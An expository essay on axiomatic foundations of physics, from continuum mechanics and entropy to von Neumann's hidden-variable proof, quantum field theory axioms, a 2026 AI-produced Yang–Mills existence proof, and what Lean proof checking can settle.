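Newton's laws describe bodies that can be treated as points. A steel beam is harder to describe, because each piece pushes on its neighbours across their common surface and can also twist them. Georg Hamel, who had written his dissertation under Hilbert, published axioms in 1908 that start from small elements of volume instead of points. For each element, mass times acceleration equals the sum of the forces. This law does not determine how the element rotates. If equal and opposite forces act along the left and right faces of a tiny cube, the total force is zero, but the cube starts to spin. The smaller the cube, the faster its spin would grow, so the forces on its top and bottom have to cancel the twist. Hamel made this condition a separate axiom and named it after Boltzmann.

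In the late 1950s Walter Noll wrote axioms for continuous bodies that are closer in style to Hilbert's geometry. A body has parts, each part has a mass, and for any two separate parts A and B there is a force f(A, B) that B exerts on A. Noll counted inertia as one of the forces. His axioms require that forces add up when one joins separate parts, and that the total force and the total torque on every part are zero. Newton's third law, that action equals reaction, is then a theorem. Let E be everything outside A and B. The forces on A, on B and on the two together must each balance, so

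f(A, B) + f(A, E) = 0,

f(B, A) + f(B, E) = 0,

f(A, E) + f(B, E) = 0.

Adding the equations for A and for B and subtracting the one for both leaves f(A, B) = −f(B, A).

In 1963 Noll derived the balance of forces and torques from the axiom that all observers agree on the rate at which the forces on a part of a body do work. If one observer drifts at velocity c and turns at rate w relative to another, the rates they calculate differ by c·F + w·M, where F is the total force and M the total torque. This difference is zero for every c and w only if F and M are both zero.

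These axioms hold for steel, honey and water, so they do not determine how any one of them moves. Predicting that also requires a law for the particular material, such as one specifying how strongly it resists being stretched. Noll required such laws to be the same for all observers, which rules out some candidates but leaves infinitely many. His axioms also assume continuous matter and do not address Hilbert's question of how it arises from atoms.

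### Carathéodory's principle

The second law of thermodynamics has several formulations. Rudolf Clausius stated that no process can have as its only result the transfer of heat from a body to a hotter one. Textbooks used arguments about imaginary engines to get from such statements to *entropy*, a quantity that never decreases in an isolated system. They often left "heat" and "hotter" undefined.

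In 1909 the mathematician Constantin Carathéodory tried to do without the engines. He considered *adiabatic* processes, which are roughly those without any exchange of heat. His principle is that arbitrarily close to every state of a system there are other states that no adiabatic process can reach from it. For systems that satisfy four further conditions, he deduced that a small amount of heat dQ absorbed in a slow process has the form

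dQ = T dS,

where T and S depend only on the state. These are the absolute temperature and the entropy.

The proof has a gap because Carathéodory's principle guarantees an entropy only locally, as B. Bernstein pointed out in 1960. Uffink illustrates this in *Bluff your way in the second law of thermodynamics* with states arranged around a cylinder. If each state can reach only those a little further round in one direction, Carathéodory's principle holds, and the angle serves as an entropy near any given state. But a series of small steps leads round the cylinder and back to the start, so no single entropy function works for all the states.

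Max Planck objected that the principle also does not determine whether entropy rises or falls. It would still hold in a world where heat could turn completely into work but work could never turn into heat. Carathéodory conceded that one has to consult experience to decide the direction.

### Entropy from an ordering of states

Lieb and Yngvason's *The Physics and Mathematics of the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (1999) starts mainly from statements about which changes are possible. They write X ≺ Y if one can turn state X into state Y using a device that returns to its initial state, with the height of a weight as the only other change. The process may be violent, as when a gas expands explosively into a larger container. One can use a weight to compress the gas again, but it then has more energy than before, and no such process will return it to its original state.

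Lieb and Yngvason consider only states of equilibrium, in which a system has settled down. They write (X, Y) for two systems side by side, tX for t times as much material in the same condition, and X ~ Y if both X ≺ Y and Y ≺ X. Their first six axioms are these:

- A1. X ~ X.
- A2. If X ≺ Y and Y ≺ Z, then X ≺ Z.
- A3. If X ≺ X′ and Y ≺ Y′, then (X, Y) ≺ (X′, Y′).
- A4. If X ≺ Y, then tX ≺ tY for every t > 0.
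- A5. X ~ (tX, (1 − t)X) for every t between 0 and 1, so one can divide a system and put it back together.
- A6. If (X, εZ₀) ≺ (Y, εZ₁) for some Z₀ and Z₁ and arbitrarily small ε, then X ≺ Y. A grain of dust makes no difference to what is possible.

They also need the *comparison hypothesis*, which is that for any two states X and Y of a system, X ≺ Y or Y ≺ X. It must also hold for divided systems, as long as the total amount of material is the same.

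To measure entropy, choose two reference states with X₀ ≺ X₁ but not X₁ ≺ X₀. The entropy S(X) is the largest share λ for which

((1 − λ)X₀, λX₁) ≺ X.

For a kilogram of water, let X₀ be water at 7 °C, X₁ water at 87 °C and X water at 47 °C. Mixing half a kilogram of each reference state produces X, so S(X) is at least 0.5. One can use slightly more hot water by first running an engine between the hot and the cold water and letting it lift a weight. An ideal engine could turn 0.531 kilograms of hot and 0.469 kilograms of cold water into a kilogram at 47 °C while lifting 100 kilograms by about 11 metres. With a larger share of hot water, the result would be too warm whatever one did, so S(X) is about 0.531. (These figures treat the heat capacity of water as constant. For states beyond the two references, λ can be negative or greater than 1, with a suitable reading of the formula.)

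This number determines the whole ordering, since X ≺ Y exactly when S(X) ≤ S(Y). To prove this, let M(λ) be the pair ((1 − λ)X₀, λX₁). By A6, M(S(X)) itself can turn into X. A pair with a larger share of X₁ cannot, so by the comparison hypothesis X can turn into M(S(X) + ε) for every ε > 0, and by A6 into M(S(X)). So X ~ M(S(X)). If S(X) ≤ S(Y), X can turn into M(S(X)), then into M(S(Y)), and then into Y, because the middle step only turns some X₀ into X₁. If S(X) > S(Y), the middle step would have to turn some X₁ into X₀, which is impossible.

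The argument assumes that if X₁ can turn into X₀ alongside the rest of the material, which does not change, it can also do so alone. Lieb and Yngvason prove this from their axioms. Suppose that X can turn into Y next to some Z that ends up unchanged. Then one nth of X can turn into one nth of Y next to one nth of Z. Since this piece of Z ends up unchanged, it can be reused for the next nth of X, and so on until all of X has become Y. The piece can be arbitrarily small, so by A6, X can turn into Y without it.

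Replacing each portion of a divided system with amounts of X₀ and X₁ also shows that the system's entropy is the sum of the portions' entropies. Choosing other reference states changes S only to aS + b, with a > 0, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

### Why any two states are comparable

Earlier systems of this kind, such as the one Robin Giles published in 1964, took the comparison hypothesis as an axiom. Lieb and Yngvason thought it was not obvious enough to be an axiom, and they devoted much of their work to deriving it. They begin with *simple systems*, whose states are given by an energy U and mechanically adjustable quantities such as volume. Using axioms about mixing, irreversibility and pressure, they prove that for any two starting states, the set of states accessible from one contains the set accessible from the other. One of the two starting states must therefore be accessible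 from the other.

To compare states of two separate bodies, they connect the bodies with a thermal link. *A Guide to Entropy and the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, their shorter account for mathematicians, calls this link a "copper thread". The bodies exchange energy until they reach equilibrium, and then behave as one simple system, whose states are comparable. Further axioms about this contact extend comparability to all combinations of simple systems. With these axioms, the units of entropy for different substances can be adjusted so that the total entropy determines which changes a compound system can undergo, even when the entropy of one part falls.

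Temperature appears only at the end, through the formula

1/T = ∂S/∂U, at fixed volume.

If a small energy dU passes from a body at temperature T₁ to one at T₂, the total entropy changes by (1/T₂ − 1/T₁)dU. This change cannot be negative, so energy flows from the higher temperature to the lower. Clausius took this as a law, but it is now a theorem, although the whole system requires 15 axioms.

Uffink calls the result true progress, but notes that it applies only to special kinds of system. Lieb and Yngvason exclude single molecules and stars, since two suns, unlike two glasses of water, cannot combine into a larger body with the same properties. Chemical reactions cause another difficulty. Hydrogen and oxygen can turn into hot water, and so can ice, but it is not clear that the cold gases can turn into ice or ice into the gases. When substances change, Lieb and Yngvason prove that entropy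 cannot fall, but not that every change in which it rises is possible.

They also do not derive their axioms from atoms. Their entropy is defined only for systems in equilibrium, whereas Boltzmann's H-theorem concerns a thin gas approaching equilibrium. According to *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (2026), the entropy calculated by counting arrangements of atoms may satisfy their axioms only approximately if parts of a system are correlated. Work on the second law still builds on this approach. According to *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026), even the very precise analysis that Lavis and Frigg published in 2025 depends on a choice of axioms that goes back to Carathéodory.

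### Hilbert's theory of 1915

In November 1915 Hilbert presented "The Foundations of Physics", in which he wanted to combine Albert Einstein's work on gravitation with Gustav Mie's theory of matter. In Mie's theory, an electron is a small region where the electromagnetic field is extremely strong. Mie changed the equations of electromagnetism for such strong fields so that the electron would hold together. Sauer (1999), in *The Relativity of Discovery*, suggests that Hilbert studied Mie's theory as early as 1913. Einstein lectured in Göttingen in the summer of 1915 and found Hilbert completely convinced by his approach to gravitation.

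Hilbert described the world by 14 functions of space and time. Ten of them, written g, determine distances and durations and so describe gravitation, and the other four describe electromagnetism. By his first axiom, there is a "world function" H such that the *action*

∫ H √|g| d⁴x

does not change, to first order, under small changes in the 14 functions. Here |g| is the size of the determinant of the ten gravitational functions. By the second axiom, H has the same value in all coordinate systems. Hilbert then took H = K + L, where K measures the curvature of space and time and L depends on the electromagnetic field. Varying the gravitational functions gives ten equations of the form

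K_μν − ½ K g_μν = terms that come from L,

which relate curvature to matter. Einstein reached the equations of general relativity in the same month by a different route.

The gravitational half of the theory survived. Physicists still derive Einstein's equations from the integral of K, which they call the Einstein–Hilbert action, and they can add an L for whatever matter they want to study. But Hilbert's larger aim required a particular L, which his axioms did not determine. According to *The changing concept of matter in H. Weyl's thought, 1918 -1930*, he was convinced that a unified theory of this kind could explain why matter comes in grains. Nobody found an L that produced electrons with the right charge and mass, and in the 1920s quantum mechanics explained atoms in a different way.

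Hilbert also noticed that four identities connect his 14 equations, and concluded that electromagnetism is an effect of gravitation. Felix Klein, among others, did not accept the synthesis as physics. In 1918 Emmy Noether proved that such identities arise whenever an action is the same in all coordinates, so they are not evidence for Mie's idea of matter. Hilbert's derivations from his axioms were mostly sound, but he had no experimental reason to believe the part that came from Mie.

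### Small axioms for special relativity

A group of logicians in Budapest has taken a more modest approach to Einstein's earlier theory, special relativity, which leaves out gravitation. Their axioms use *first-order logic*, which allows statements about all observers, events or numbers, but not about all sets of them. In *A logic road from special relativity to general relativity* (2010), Hajnal Andréka, Judit Madarász, István Németi and Gergely Székely use a short list of this kind. One axiom gives the numbers used as coordinates the usual rules of arithmetic. The others, in simplified form, concern *inertial* observers, who move without acceleration:

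- Every observer finds that light travels at speed 1 in every direction.
- All observers describe the same events.
- Each observer is at rest in his or her own coordinates.
- Two observers agree on the distance between two events if both regard them as simultaneous.

One can deduce from these that moving clocks run slow. Let a clock consist of two mirrors at a distance L, with light going back and forth between them. For an observer who moves with the clock, each crossing takes a time L. Another observer sees the clock move sideways at speed v, so the light has to travel along a slanted path. If the crossing takes a time t for this observer, then t² = L² + v²t², and

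t = L / √(1 − v²).

Both observers use the same L because they agree on distances at right angles to the motion.

The axioms also imply that no inertial observer moves faster than light if space has at least two dimensions. The theorem fails in one dimension because exchanging space and time turns an observer at rest into one who moves infinitely fast, while light still has speed 1. Mike Stannett and Németi used a computer to check the proof in 2014.

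With such small axioms, one can find out exactly which assumptions a result needs. In the *twin paradox*, a twin who travels away and returns is younger than the one who stayed at home. Madarász, Németi and Székely showed in 2006 that axioms for inertial observers are not enough to prove this for a twin who accelerates smoothly, even with the natural assumption that an accelerating clock agrees at each moment with an inertial one moving alongside it. The proof also needs an axiom that rules out certain gaps between numbers. The group obtained axioms for general relativity from the same starting point, by admitting accelerated observers and requiring the laws to hold only in each observer's immediate surroundings. None of this explains why light has the same speed for everyone, which remains an axiom supported by experiments.

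### Von Neumann's axioms for quantum mechanics

By 1926 physicists had two versions of quantum mechanics, one that used matrices and one that used waves. They gave the same predictions but looked entirely different. Von Neumann, who had worked with Hilbert in Göttingen, extracted their common structure in a book of 1932. In simplified form, his axioms for a measurement are these:

- The state of a system is an arrow φ of length 1 in a *Hilbert space*, which has lengths and angles like ordinary space but uses complex numbers and may have infinitely many dimensions.
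- Each physical quantity corresponds to a *Hermitian operator* R, a kind of matrix that acts on these arrows.
- A measurement gives one of the *eigenvalues* of R, which are numbers one can calculate from it. The average over many systems in the state φ is the inner product (Rφ, φ).

A further rule, Schrödinger's equation, describes how the state changes between measurements.

The spin of an electron is the simplest example. Measuring it along any direction gives +1 or −1, in suitable units. If the spin points up, measuring it at an angle θ to the vertical gives +1 with probability (1 + cos θ)/2. The result is therefore always +1 along the vertical, and +1 half of the time along the horizontal. No one can measure the vertical and horizontal spin at once. The mathematical counterpart is that their operators Z and X do not *commute*, which means that ZX and XZ are different.

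### The proof against hidden variables

It was natural to ask whether these probabilities only reflect ignorance, as they do in the theory of gases. Perhaps each electron has further properties, called *hidden variables*, that determine every result in advance. Von Neumann gave an argument against this possibility, which Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, trace to four assumptions:

- A′. In any collection of systems, each physical quantity has an average.
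- B′. The average of a sum of quantities is the sum of their averages, even if nobody can measure the quantities together.
- I. Quantities correspond one to one to Hermitian operators, and a function of a quantity corresponds to the same function of its operator.
- II. The sum of two quantities corresponds to the sum of their operators.

Von Neumann proved that the average of every quantity R is then Tr(UR), where U is an operator that depends only on the collection of systems, and Tr, the *trace*, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. He also proved that no U makes every quantity free of random variation. Yet if hidden variables existed, one could in principle select systems with identical hidden-variable values, and no quantity would vary within that collection.

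Spin shows why. If Z and X are the operators for vertical and horizontal spin, the operator for spin along the diagonal halfway between them is (Z + X)/√2. Measuring any of these three spins gives +1 or −1, so the quantity Z + X has the values √2 and −√2. In a collection without variation, the average of each quantity is its value, so assumption B′ requires √2 or −√2 to be the sum of two numbers that are each +1 or −1, which is impossible.

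Von Neumann concluded that "the present system of quantum mechanics would have to be objectively false" for a description without chance to be possible.

In 1935 the German philosopher and mathematician Grete Hermann objected to B′. She noted that in quantum mechanics averages add up for every state φ because of the formula (Rφ, φ), but a collection picked out by hidden variables need not be described by such a state. Assuming that averages also add up for such a collection means assuming that the hidden variables don't affect the results, which was the claim to be proved. She concluded that the proof is circular. *Grete Hermann* (2008) reports that physicists almost completely ignored her for nearly 30 years. In 1952 David Bohm published a hidden-variable theory that gives the same predictions as quantum mechanics.

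John Bell made the same objection as Hermann in 1966, without knowing of her work. He wrote of additivity that "there is no reason to demand it individually of the hypothetical dispersion free states", by which he meant the collections without variation. Only averages over these states have to agree with quantum mechanics. He included a model for spin that violates B′ for individual electrons but satisfies it on average. In a simplified version, each electron with spin up has a hidden number λ, spread evenly between 0 and 1. A measurement at an angle θ to the vertical gives +1 if λ is less than (1 + cos θ)/2, and −1 otherwise. An electron with λ = 0.6 has the values +1 along the vertical, −1 along the horizontal and +1 along the diagonal. So Z + X has the value √2, while the separate values of Z and X add up to 0. But over all electrons, Z has the average 1, X has the average 0, and Z + X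 has the average √2 × (0.854 − 0.146) = 1, as quantum mechanics requires.

### The defence of von Neumann

In 1988 Bell called von Neumann's impossibility proof foolish. Jeffrey Bub argued in 2010 that this was unfair, and Dieks (2018) developed the defence in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, arguing that von Neumann did not claim to have excluded every hidden-variable theory. Von Neumann's sentence about quantum mechanics being "objectively false" ends a passage about assumptions I and II. On this reading, it means that a theory with hidden variables has to give up the quantum mechanical relations between physical quantities. Von Neumann also wrote that quantum mechanics might be false and that it would be an exaggeration to say causality had been disposed of.

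Dieks also denies that B′ could be an unjustified assumption, because he thinks von Neumann used it as a definition, and a definition cannot be false. If nobody can measure R and S together, it is unclear what R + S means. On Dieks's reading, B′ defines it as the quantity whose average is always the sum of the averages of R and S.

Mermin and Schack reply that assumption II already defines the sum, as the quantity that corresponds to the sum of the operators. Given that definition, B′ is a substantial claim, and one can reject it for hidden states while keeping everything else. They point out that von Neumann himself blamed I and II for the contradiction and never considered B′.

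This seems right about the logic, since the spin model keeps the usual operators and gives up only B′. Dieks is more persuasive about von Neumann's intentions and the history. He shows that leading physicists in the 1950s did not think Bohm had refuted von Neumann. They criticized Bohm's theory because its measurements do not generally reveal properties the particles already had, a feature one would expect from von Neumann's result.

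Both sides agree that the mathematics is correct and that it does not rule out Bohm's theory. Von Neumann's theorem shows that hidden values cannot obey the same additive relations as the operators. Many people took it to show that no theory without chance could reproduce the predictions of quantum mechanics. Hermann had already separated the two claims. She considered the reply that the correspondence between quantities and operators is simply an axiom, and answered that one cannot replace the physical question of whether more precise predictions are possible with the mathematical question of whether the existing formalism could express them. Mermin and Schack say they cannot fully follow the last paragraph and a half of her section on von Neumann, where she makes this argument, but the argument reads like an answer to the defence that Bub and Dieks later gave.

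### Gleason's theorem

In 1957 Andrew Gleason showed how much one can prove without B′. Consider a measurement with three possible results, which correspond to three arrows at right angles to each other. A rule p assigns each arrow a probability, and the probabilities in every such triple add up to 1. Gleason assumed that the probability of an arrow does not depend on which triple one measures. He proved that p must then have the form

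p(v) = (Uv, v)

for some operator U. This is von Neumann's formula again, and it holds in every Hilbert space of three or more dimensions. In two dimensions it can fail, as it does for the individual electrons in the spin model.

The theorem rules out a large class of hidden variables. If such variables determined every result, p(v) would always be 0 or 1. But p(v) = (Uv, v) changes gradually as v turns, so it could not jump from 0 to 1 and would have to be the same for all arrows. The three probabilities in a triple would then add up to 0 or 3 instead of 1.

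Bell published his own proof of this conclusion in the paper in which he criticized von Neumann. He then questioned its assumption too, because the result of a measurement may depend on what else one measures at the same time. Theories with this property are called *contextual*, and Bohm's is one of them. So the theorem excludes only non-contextual hidden variables.

### Quantum theory from principles about information

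Gleason assumed Hilbert space, but it is not obvious why nature should be described by complex numbers and operators. In 2001 Lucien Hardy derived them from five axioms about probabilities and measurements. He compared N, the largest number of states that a single measurement can tell apart with certainty, with K, the number of probabilities needed to specify any state. (Hardy did not require the probabilities to add up to 1, because the system may be absent.) N is 2 for both a classical coin and the spin of an electron, but K is 2 for the coin and 4 for the spin.

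One axiom requires both K and N to multiply when two systems are combined. Together with the other axioms, this implies that K is a power of N. If K = N, the theory is classical probability. Another axiom excludes this case by requiring a continuous, reversible path between any two *pure* states, which are states that are not mixtures of others. A coin has only two pure states, heads and tails, so no continuous path joins them, whereas a spin can turn gradually from up to down. The next possibility is K = N², which is quantum theory.

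The rule for combined systems also helps explain why quantum mechanics uses complex numbers. With real numbers alone, K would be N(N + 1)/2. This is 3 for one spin and 10 for two, but the rule requires 3 × 3 = 9 for two. Hardy's least convincing axiom is "simplicity", which sets K to the smallest value the other axioms allow. It rules out K = N³ and higher powers without giving a physical reason.

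In 2011, Giulio Chiribella, Giacomo Mauro D'Ariano and Paolo Perinotti published a derivation that does not need this axiom. Five of their principles hold for both classical and quantum systems. For instance, later choices cannot affect the probabilities of earlier results, and measurements on the parts of a combined system are enough to identify its state. The sixth, *purification*, holds only in quantum theory. It requires that any system whose state is uncertain can be treated as part of a larger system in a pure state, in essentially only one way. Two electrons can be in a pure state in which the spin of each is equally likely to be up or down. This is impossible for two coins, because anyone who knows the exact state of the pair also knows the state of each coin.

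These derivations replace the mathematical assumption of a Hilbert space with principles stated in terms of experiments. They do not settle what happens during a measurement, and they leave out the forces and energies needed to calculate how an atom behaves. Both apply only to systems with finite N, which excludes even a single particle moving through space, as well as the quantum fields that physicists use to describe particles and forces.

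## Axioms for quantum field theory and the 2026 Yang–Mills proof

Von Neumann's axioms leave open which forces act and how many particles there are. Physicists settle both with *quantum field theory*, which describes particles and forces by quantum fields spread over space and time. Its predictions are the most accurate in physics, with the calculated and measured strength of the electron's magnetism agreeing to about one part in a trillion. But until 2026 nobody had proved that a quantum field theory with interacting particles can exist in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. In October 2026 OpenAI announced such a proof for Yang–Mills theory, which underlies the physics of the nuclear forces.

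### Why the fields had no definition

A quantum field's average over a region fluctuates more as the region gets smaller. For the simplest field in four dimensions, the variance of the average over a region of size r is proportional to 1/r². At a single point the variance is infinite, so the field has no value there. Yet the equations for interacting particles contain products such as φ⁴, the fourth power of a field φ at a single point.

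Physicists get round this by *renormalization*. They first ignore all fluctuations below some tiny distance. Then they let this distance shrink and adjust the masses and interaction strengths in the equations so that the predictions stay finite. This works if one expands the predictions in powers of the interaction strength, and it makes every term of the series finite. The series as a whole very probably diverges, however. An ordinary integral has the same defect:

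Z(λ) = (1/√(2π)) ∫ exp(−x²/2 − λx⁴) dx = 1 − 3λ + 52.5λ² − …

For λ = 0.01, the terms shrink from 0.03 to about 0.0004 at the seventh and then grow without limit. The first few terms approximate Z very well, but the integral defines it. In quantum field theory, physicists had a series like this but no integral to define the quantity it approximated.

The series is also of little use where the interaction is strong. Antipov (2026) explains in *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами* that the quarks' own masses account for only a small part of a proton's mass. The rest comes from their motion and from the energy of the gluons, which carry the force between them.

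Few people tried to close the gap. According to 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), a post on a physicist's blog, most physicists knew too little mathematics to try, and most mathematicians knew too little physics. The problem also seemed too hard to build a career on, and not urgent enough, because simulations and approximations worked.

### Wightman's axioms

In the early 1950s Arthur Wightman listed what every quantum field theory should satisfy, whatever its forces. He published the axioms with Lars Gårding in 1964. In plain words, they are these:

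- The states form a Hilbert space. Shifts in space and time, rotations and changes to a moving observer act on the states without changing any probability.
- No observer ever finds a negative energy.
- Exactly one state, the *vacuum*, looks the same from everywhere and to every observer.
- A field becomes an operator once one averages it over a small region of space and time with a smooth weight. The symmetries of relativity act on these averages as they do on the regions.
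- If no light signal can pass between two regions, the fields in them commute. (Fields like the electron's do so up to a minus sign.)
- By applying fields to the vacuum, one can come as close as one likes to any state.

The fifth axiom ensures that measurements in one region do not affect the statistics in the other. One testable consequence of the axioms together is that the laws of physics stay the same if one simultaneously exchanges particles and antiparticles, mirrors space and reverses time.

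Wightman also proved that one can recover the whole theory from the vacuum averages of products of fields, φ(x₁)φ(x₂)…φ(xₙ), for all n. To build a theory, one therefore need only construct these functions and check their properties.

Hilbert had shown that axioms are consistent by giving a model of them. Wightman's axioms have an easy model, the *free field*, but its particles do not interact. The axioms would be of little use to physics if this were their only kind of model.

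### Building a theory in Euclidean space

A state with energy E changes in time by the factor e^(−iEt), which oscillates for ever. Sums of such factors are hard to control. If one replaces t with −iτ, the factor becomes e^(−Eτ), which shrinks. The same replacement turns the x² − t² of relativity into x² + τ², the ordinary squared distance of Euclid's geometry. In d dimensions, a field with a φ⁴ interaction then takes each possible shape with a probability proportional to e^(−S), where

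S = ∫ [½|∇φ|² + ½m²φ² + λφ⁴] dᵈx.

Defining the theory requires showing that a probability measure, in Kolmogorov's sense, exists on the set of all fields. This measure is the counterpart of the missing integral.

Konrad Osterwalder and Robert Schrader worked out in 1973 and 1975 when one can carry such a theory back to real time. The averages of φ(x₁)…φ(xₙ) have to satisfy these conditions:

- They are not too singular when points come together, and do not grow too fast with n.
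- They stay the same under all shifts and rotations of the d-dimensional space.
- The order of the points does not matter.
- Groups of points that are far apart become independent.
- They are *reflection positive*.

The last condition applies to any quantity F that depends only on the field at times τ > 0. If ΘF is the mirror image of F at negative times, with complex numbers conjugated, then the average of ΘF × F must not be negative.

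In the simplest example, the field depends only on time and the average of φ(τ)φ(τ′) is e^(−m|τ−τ′|). If F = c₁φ(τ₁) + c₂φ(τ₂) with real c₁ and c₂, the average of ΘF × F is

(c₁e^(−mτ₁) + c₂e^(−mτ₂))²,

which is zero or more. There is also a random function for which the average is e^(−(τ−τ′)²). For this one, some choices of c₁ and c₂ give a negative result, so no quantum theory corresponds to it.

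Reflection positivity makes it possible to build the Hilbert space. Each F becomes a state whose squared length is the average of ΘF × F, which is why that average may not be negative. Moving F forward by τ acts on the states as e^(−Hτ), where H is the energy operator. The operator e^(−iHt) then gives the motion in real time. Rotations that mix τ with a direction in space become changes between observers in relative motion.

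### Two and three dimensions

James Glimm and Arthur Jaffe began in the 1960s to construct fields with a φ⁴ interaction. A convenient method starts with a grid of spacing a inside a finite box. The field then has values at only finitely many points, and e^(−S) is an ordinary probability density. One lets a shrink to zero and the box grow to fill all space, and must prove that the averages converge. Reflection positivity holds on the grid and survives the limit, because a limit of nonnegative numbers is nonnegative. The grid breaks rotation symmetry, which must be recovered in the limit.

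In two dimensions (one of space and one of time), the variance C of the field at a grid point grows like log(1/a). Replacing φ⁴ with φ⁴ − 6Cφ² + 3C² removes the infinities from the series. But this expression can be as low as −6C², so some fields receive an enormous weight as a shrinks. Edward Nelson showed in 1966 that such fields are so improbable that the total weight stays finite. In 1974 Glimm, Jaffe and Thomas Spencer proved that the theory satisfies all of Wightman's axioms if the interaction is weak.

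In three dimensions C grows like 1/a, and the mass needs a further correction that also becomes infinite. Glimm and Jaffe proved in 1973 that the energy still has a lower limit. By 1976 others, including Osterwalder, had verified the axioms for weak interactions.

These fields were the first interacting models of the axioms, though they do not describe our world. They can be constructed because the interaction weakens at short distances, where the infinities arise. At a length ℓ its effective strength is about λℓ^(4−d), which tends to zero with ℓ if d is 2 or 3.

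### No interaction in four dimensions

For d = 4 this power of ℓ disappears, and a finer effect decides the matter. If the strength is λ₀ at the grid spacing a, physicists' approximate calculations give

1/λ(ℓ) = 1/λ₀ + c log(ℓ/a)

at a longer distance ℓ, with a positive constant c. So λ(ℓ) is at most 1/(c log(ℓ/a)), however large λ₀ may be. When a tends to zero, the interaction disappears at every fixed distance.

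Michael Aizenman and Hugo Duminil-Copin proved in 2021 that this is what happens. Every field that one obtains from the φ⁴ grid in four dimensions by letting the spacing shrink is free. For a free field, the average of a product of four field values is

⟨φ₁φ₂⟩⟨φ₃φ₄⟩ + ⟨φ₁φ₃⟩⟨φ₂φ₄⟩ + ⟨φ₁φ₄⟩⟨φ₂φ₃⟩,

where the brackets denote averages, and any difference from this sum indicates an interaction. Aizenman had shown in the early 1980s that the difference is limited by how often two random paths, each joining two of the four points, are expected to meet. In five or more dimensions such paths almost always miss each other. In four dimensions the expected number of meetings does not tend to zero. But paths that meet once tend to meet many more times, at many different scales, so the probability that they meet at all is smaller than the expected number by a factor that grows with log(1/a). That was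 enough to make the difference disappear.

The theorem rules out the most natural construction of the simplest interacting field. It does not cover fields that also interact with other fields, such as the Higgs field, but physicists suspect that the Higgs field and electromagnetism have the same problem.

### Yang–Mills theory and the mass gap

Chen-Ning Yang and Robert Mills published their theory in 1954. *4 gravitons* notes that it describes every force except gravity, with electromagnetism as its simplest case. DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026) explains the idea with clocks. If every city sets its clocks as it likes, a traveller needs to know how to convert the time from one place to the next. The field A contains these conversions for every direction at every point. In electromagnetism, converting is like turning the hand of a clock, and the order of two turns does not matter. In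 Yang–Mills theory the conversions belong to a larger group G, such as the rotations of a ball, where the order does matter. The strength of the field is then

F_μν = ∂_μA_ν − ∂_νA_μ + (A_μA_ν − A_νA_μ).

The bracket is zero in electromagnetism, so light beams pass through each other almost undisturbed. In Yang–Mills theory it makes the field act on itself, so gluons attract and repel other gluons.

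Yang and Mills knew their theory had a serious flaw. It seemed to predict charged particles with no mass, and nobody had ever seen any. According to DoNews, Wolfgang Pauli had found similar equations earlier but did not publish them because of this problem, while Yang thought the theory too beautiful to hold back.

In 1973 David Gross and Frank Wilczek, and independently David Politzer, found that the strength g of the interaction changes with distance in the opposite way to λ:

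1/g(ℓ)² = 1/g(L)² + c log(L/ℓ)

for ℓ shorter than L. The interaction therefore fades at short distances, as it does for φ⁴ in two and three dimensions, and there was good reason to expect that the theory exists. At long distances it becomes strong, and the fields should bind so tightly that no massless particle remains.

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a proof that, for every suitable group G, quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four-dimensional spacetime and has a *mass gap*. The theory must satisfy axioms at least as strong as those of Wightman or of Osterwalder and Schrader. A mass gap is a number Δ > 0 such that every state except the vacuum has energy at least Δ. In the Euclidean version, this means that correlations between points a large distance τ apart fall off like e^(−Δτ). For the group of the strong force, simulations put Δ at nearly twice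 the rest energy of a proton.

The two parts are separate, since the free electromagnetic field exists and has no gap. The gap is the harder part because no power series can reveal it. On a grid of spacing a, the expected gap is proportional to

(1/a) × e^(−1/(cg²)).

The expansion of this function in powers of g is zero at every order.

### The grid version and OpenAI's proof

In 1974 Kenneth Wilson found how to put Yang–Mills theory on a grid. Each edge carries an element of the gauge group G, which converts the reference frame at one end to the one at the other. Going once round a small square multiplies four of these elements, and the further the product is from the identity, the stronger the field there. The probability of a configuration is proportional to exp(βS), where S adds up how close the product around each square is to the identity, and β is proportional to 1/g², with g the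 coupling strength. No infinities arise on the grid. To reach continuous space, the grid spacing a must shrink toward zero while β grows only in proportion to log(1/a). For the strong force, making the grid a thousand times finer raises β (in its usual units) by only about 6.

In the 1980s Tadeusz Bałaban proved bounds for the grid theory in a finite box that do not get worse as the spacing shrinks, but nobody completed the construction. In May 2026 *lgt*, a library of proofs written for Lean, included a complete proof of a mass gap on the grid for small β. When β is small, the elements on neighbouring edges hardly influence each other, so correlations die out quickly. But a small β corresponds to a coarse grid, and the construction requires the limit in which the spacing shrinks to zero.

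OpenAI's model took the construction to the continuum limit. Antipov (2026), in *Нейросеть OpenAI поставила физиков в тупик*, reports that the model produced a first proof in September 2026 and completed a formal version in Lean in October. OpenAI announced the result on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, together with two others from mathematics and computer science. It described its manuscripts as a form of "raw research data" and said it had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" for them. Two other researchers, Ethan Sussman and Levent Alpöge, were using AI on the same problem, but according to OpenAI's timeline, it had its result before they posted their unfinished work.

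The proof covers pure Yang–Mills theory, which contains the force fields but no matter. It shows that the theory exists but leaves the mass gap open. It also does not show that the limit is unique as the box grows infinitely large, so different sequences of growing boxes might lead to different theories. The proof therefore solves the first half of the prize problem, and nobody has claimed the prize money.

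### What a check in Lean settles

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that people took about 20 years to write a computer-checkable proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing balls. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Nobody reads such proofs, which is a new difficulty.

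If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, apart from the small risk of an error in Lean itself, such as the one discovered in the summer of 2026. Someone also has to run the check independently, which can take a lot of computing power. To check Fermat's Last Theorem, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long promoted Lean, needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

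Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Buzzard illustrates this in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers if n is at least 3. Lean accepts this statement as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

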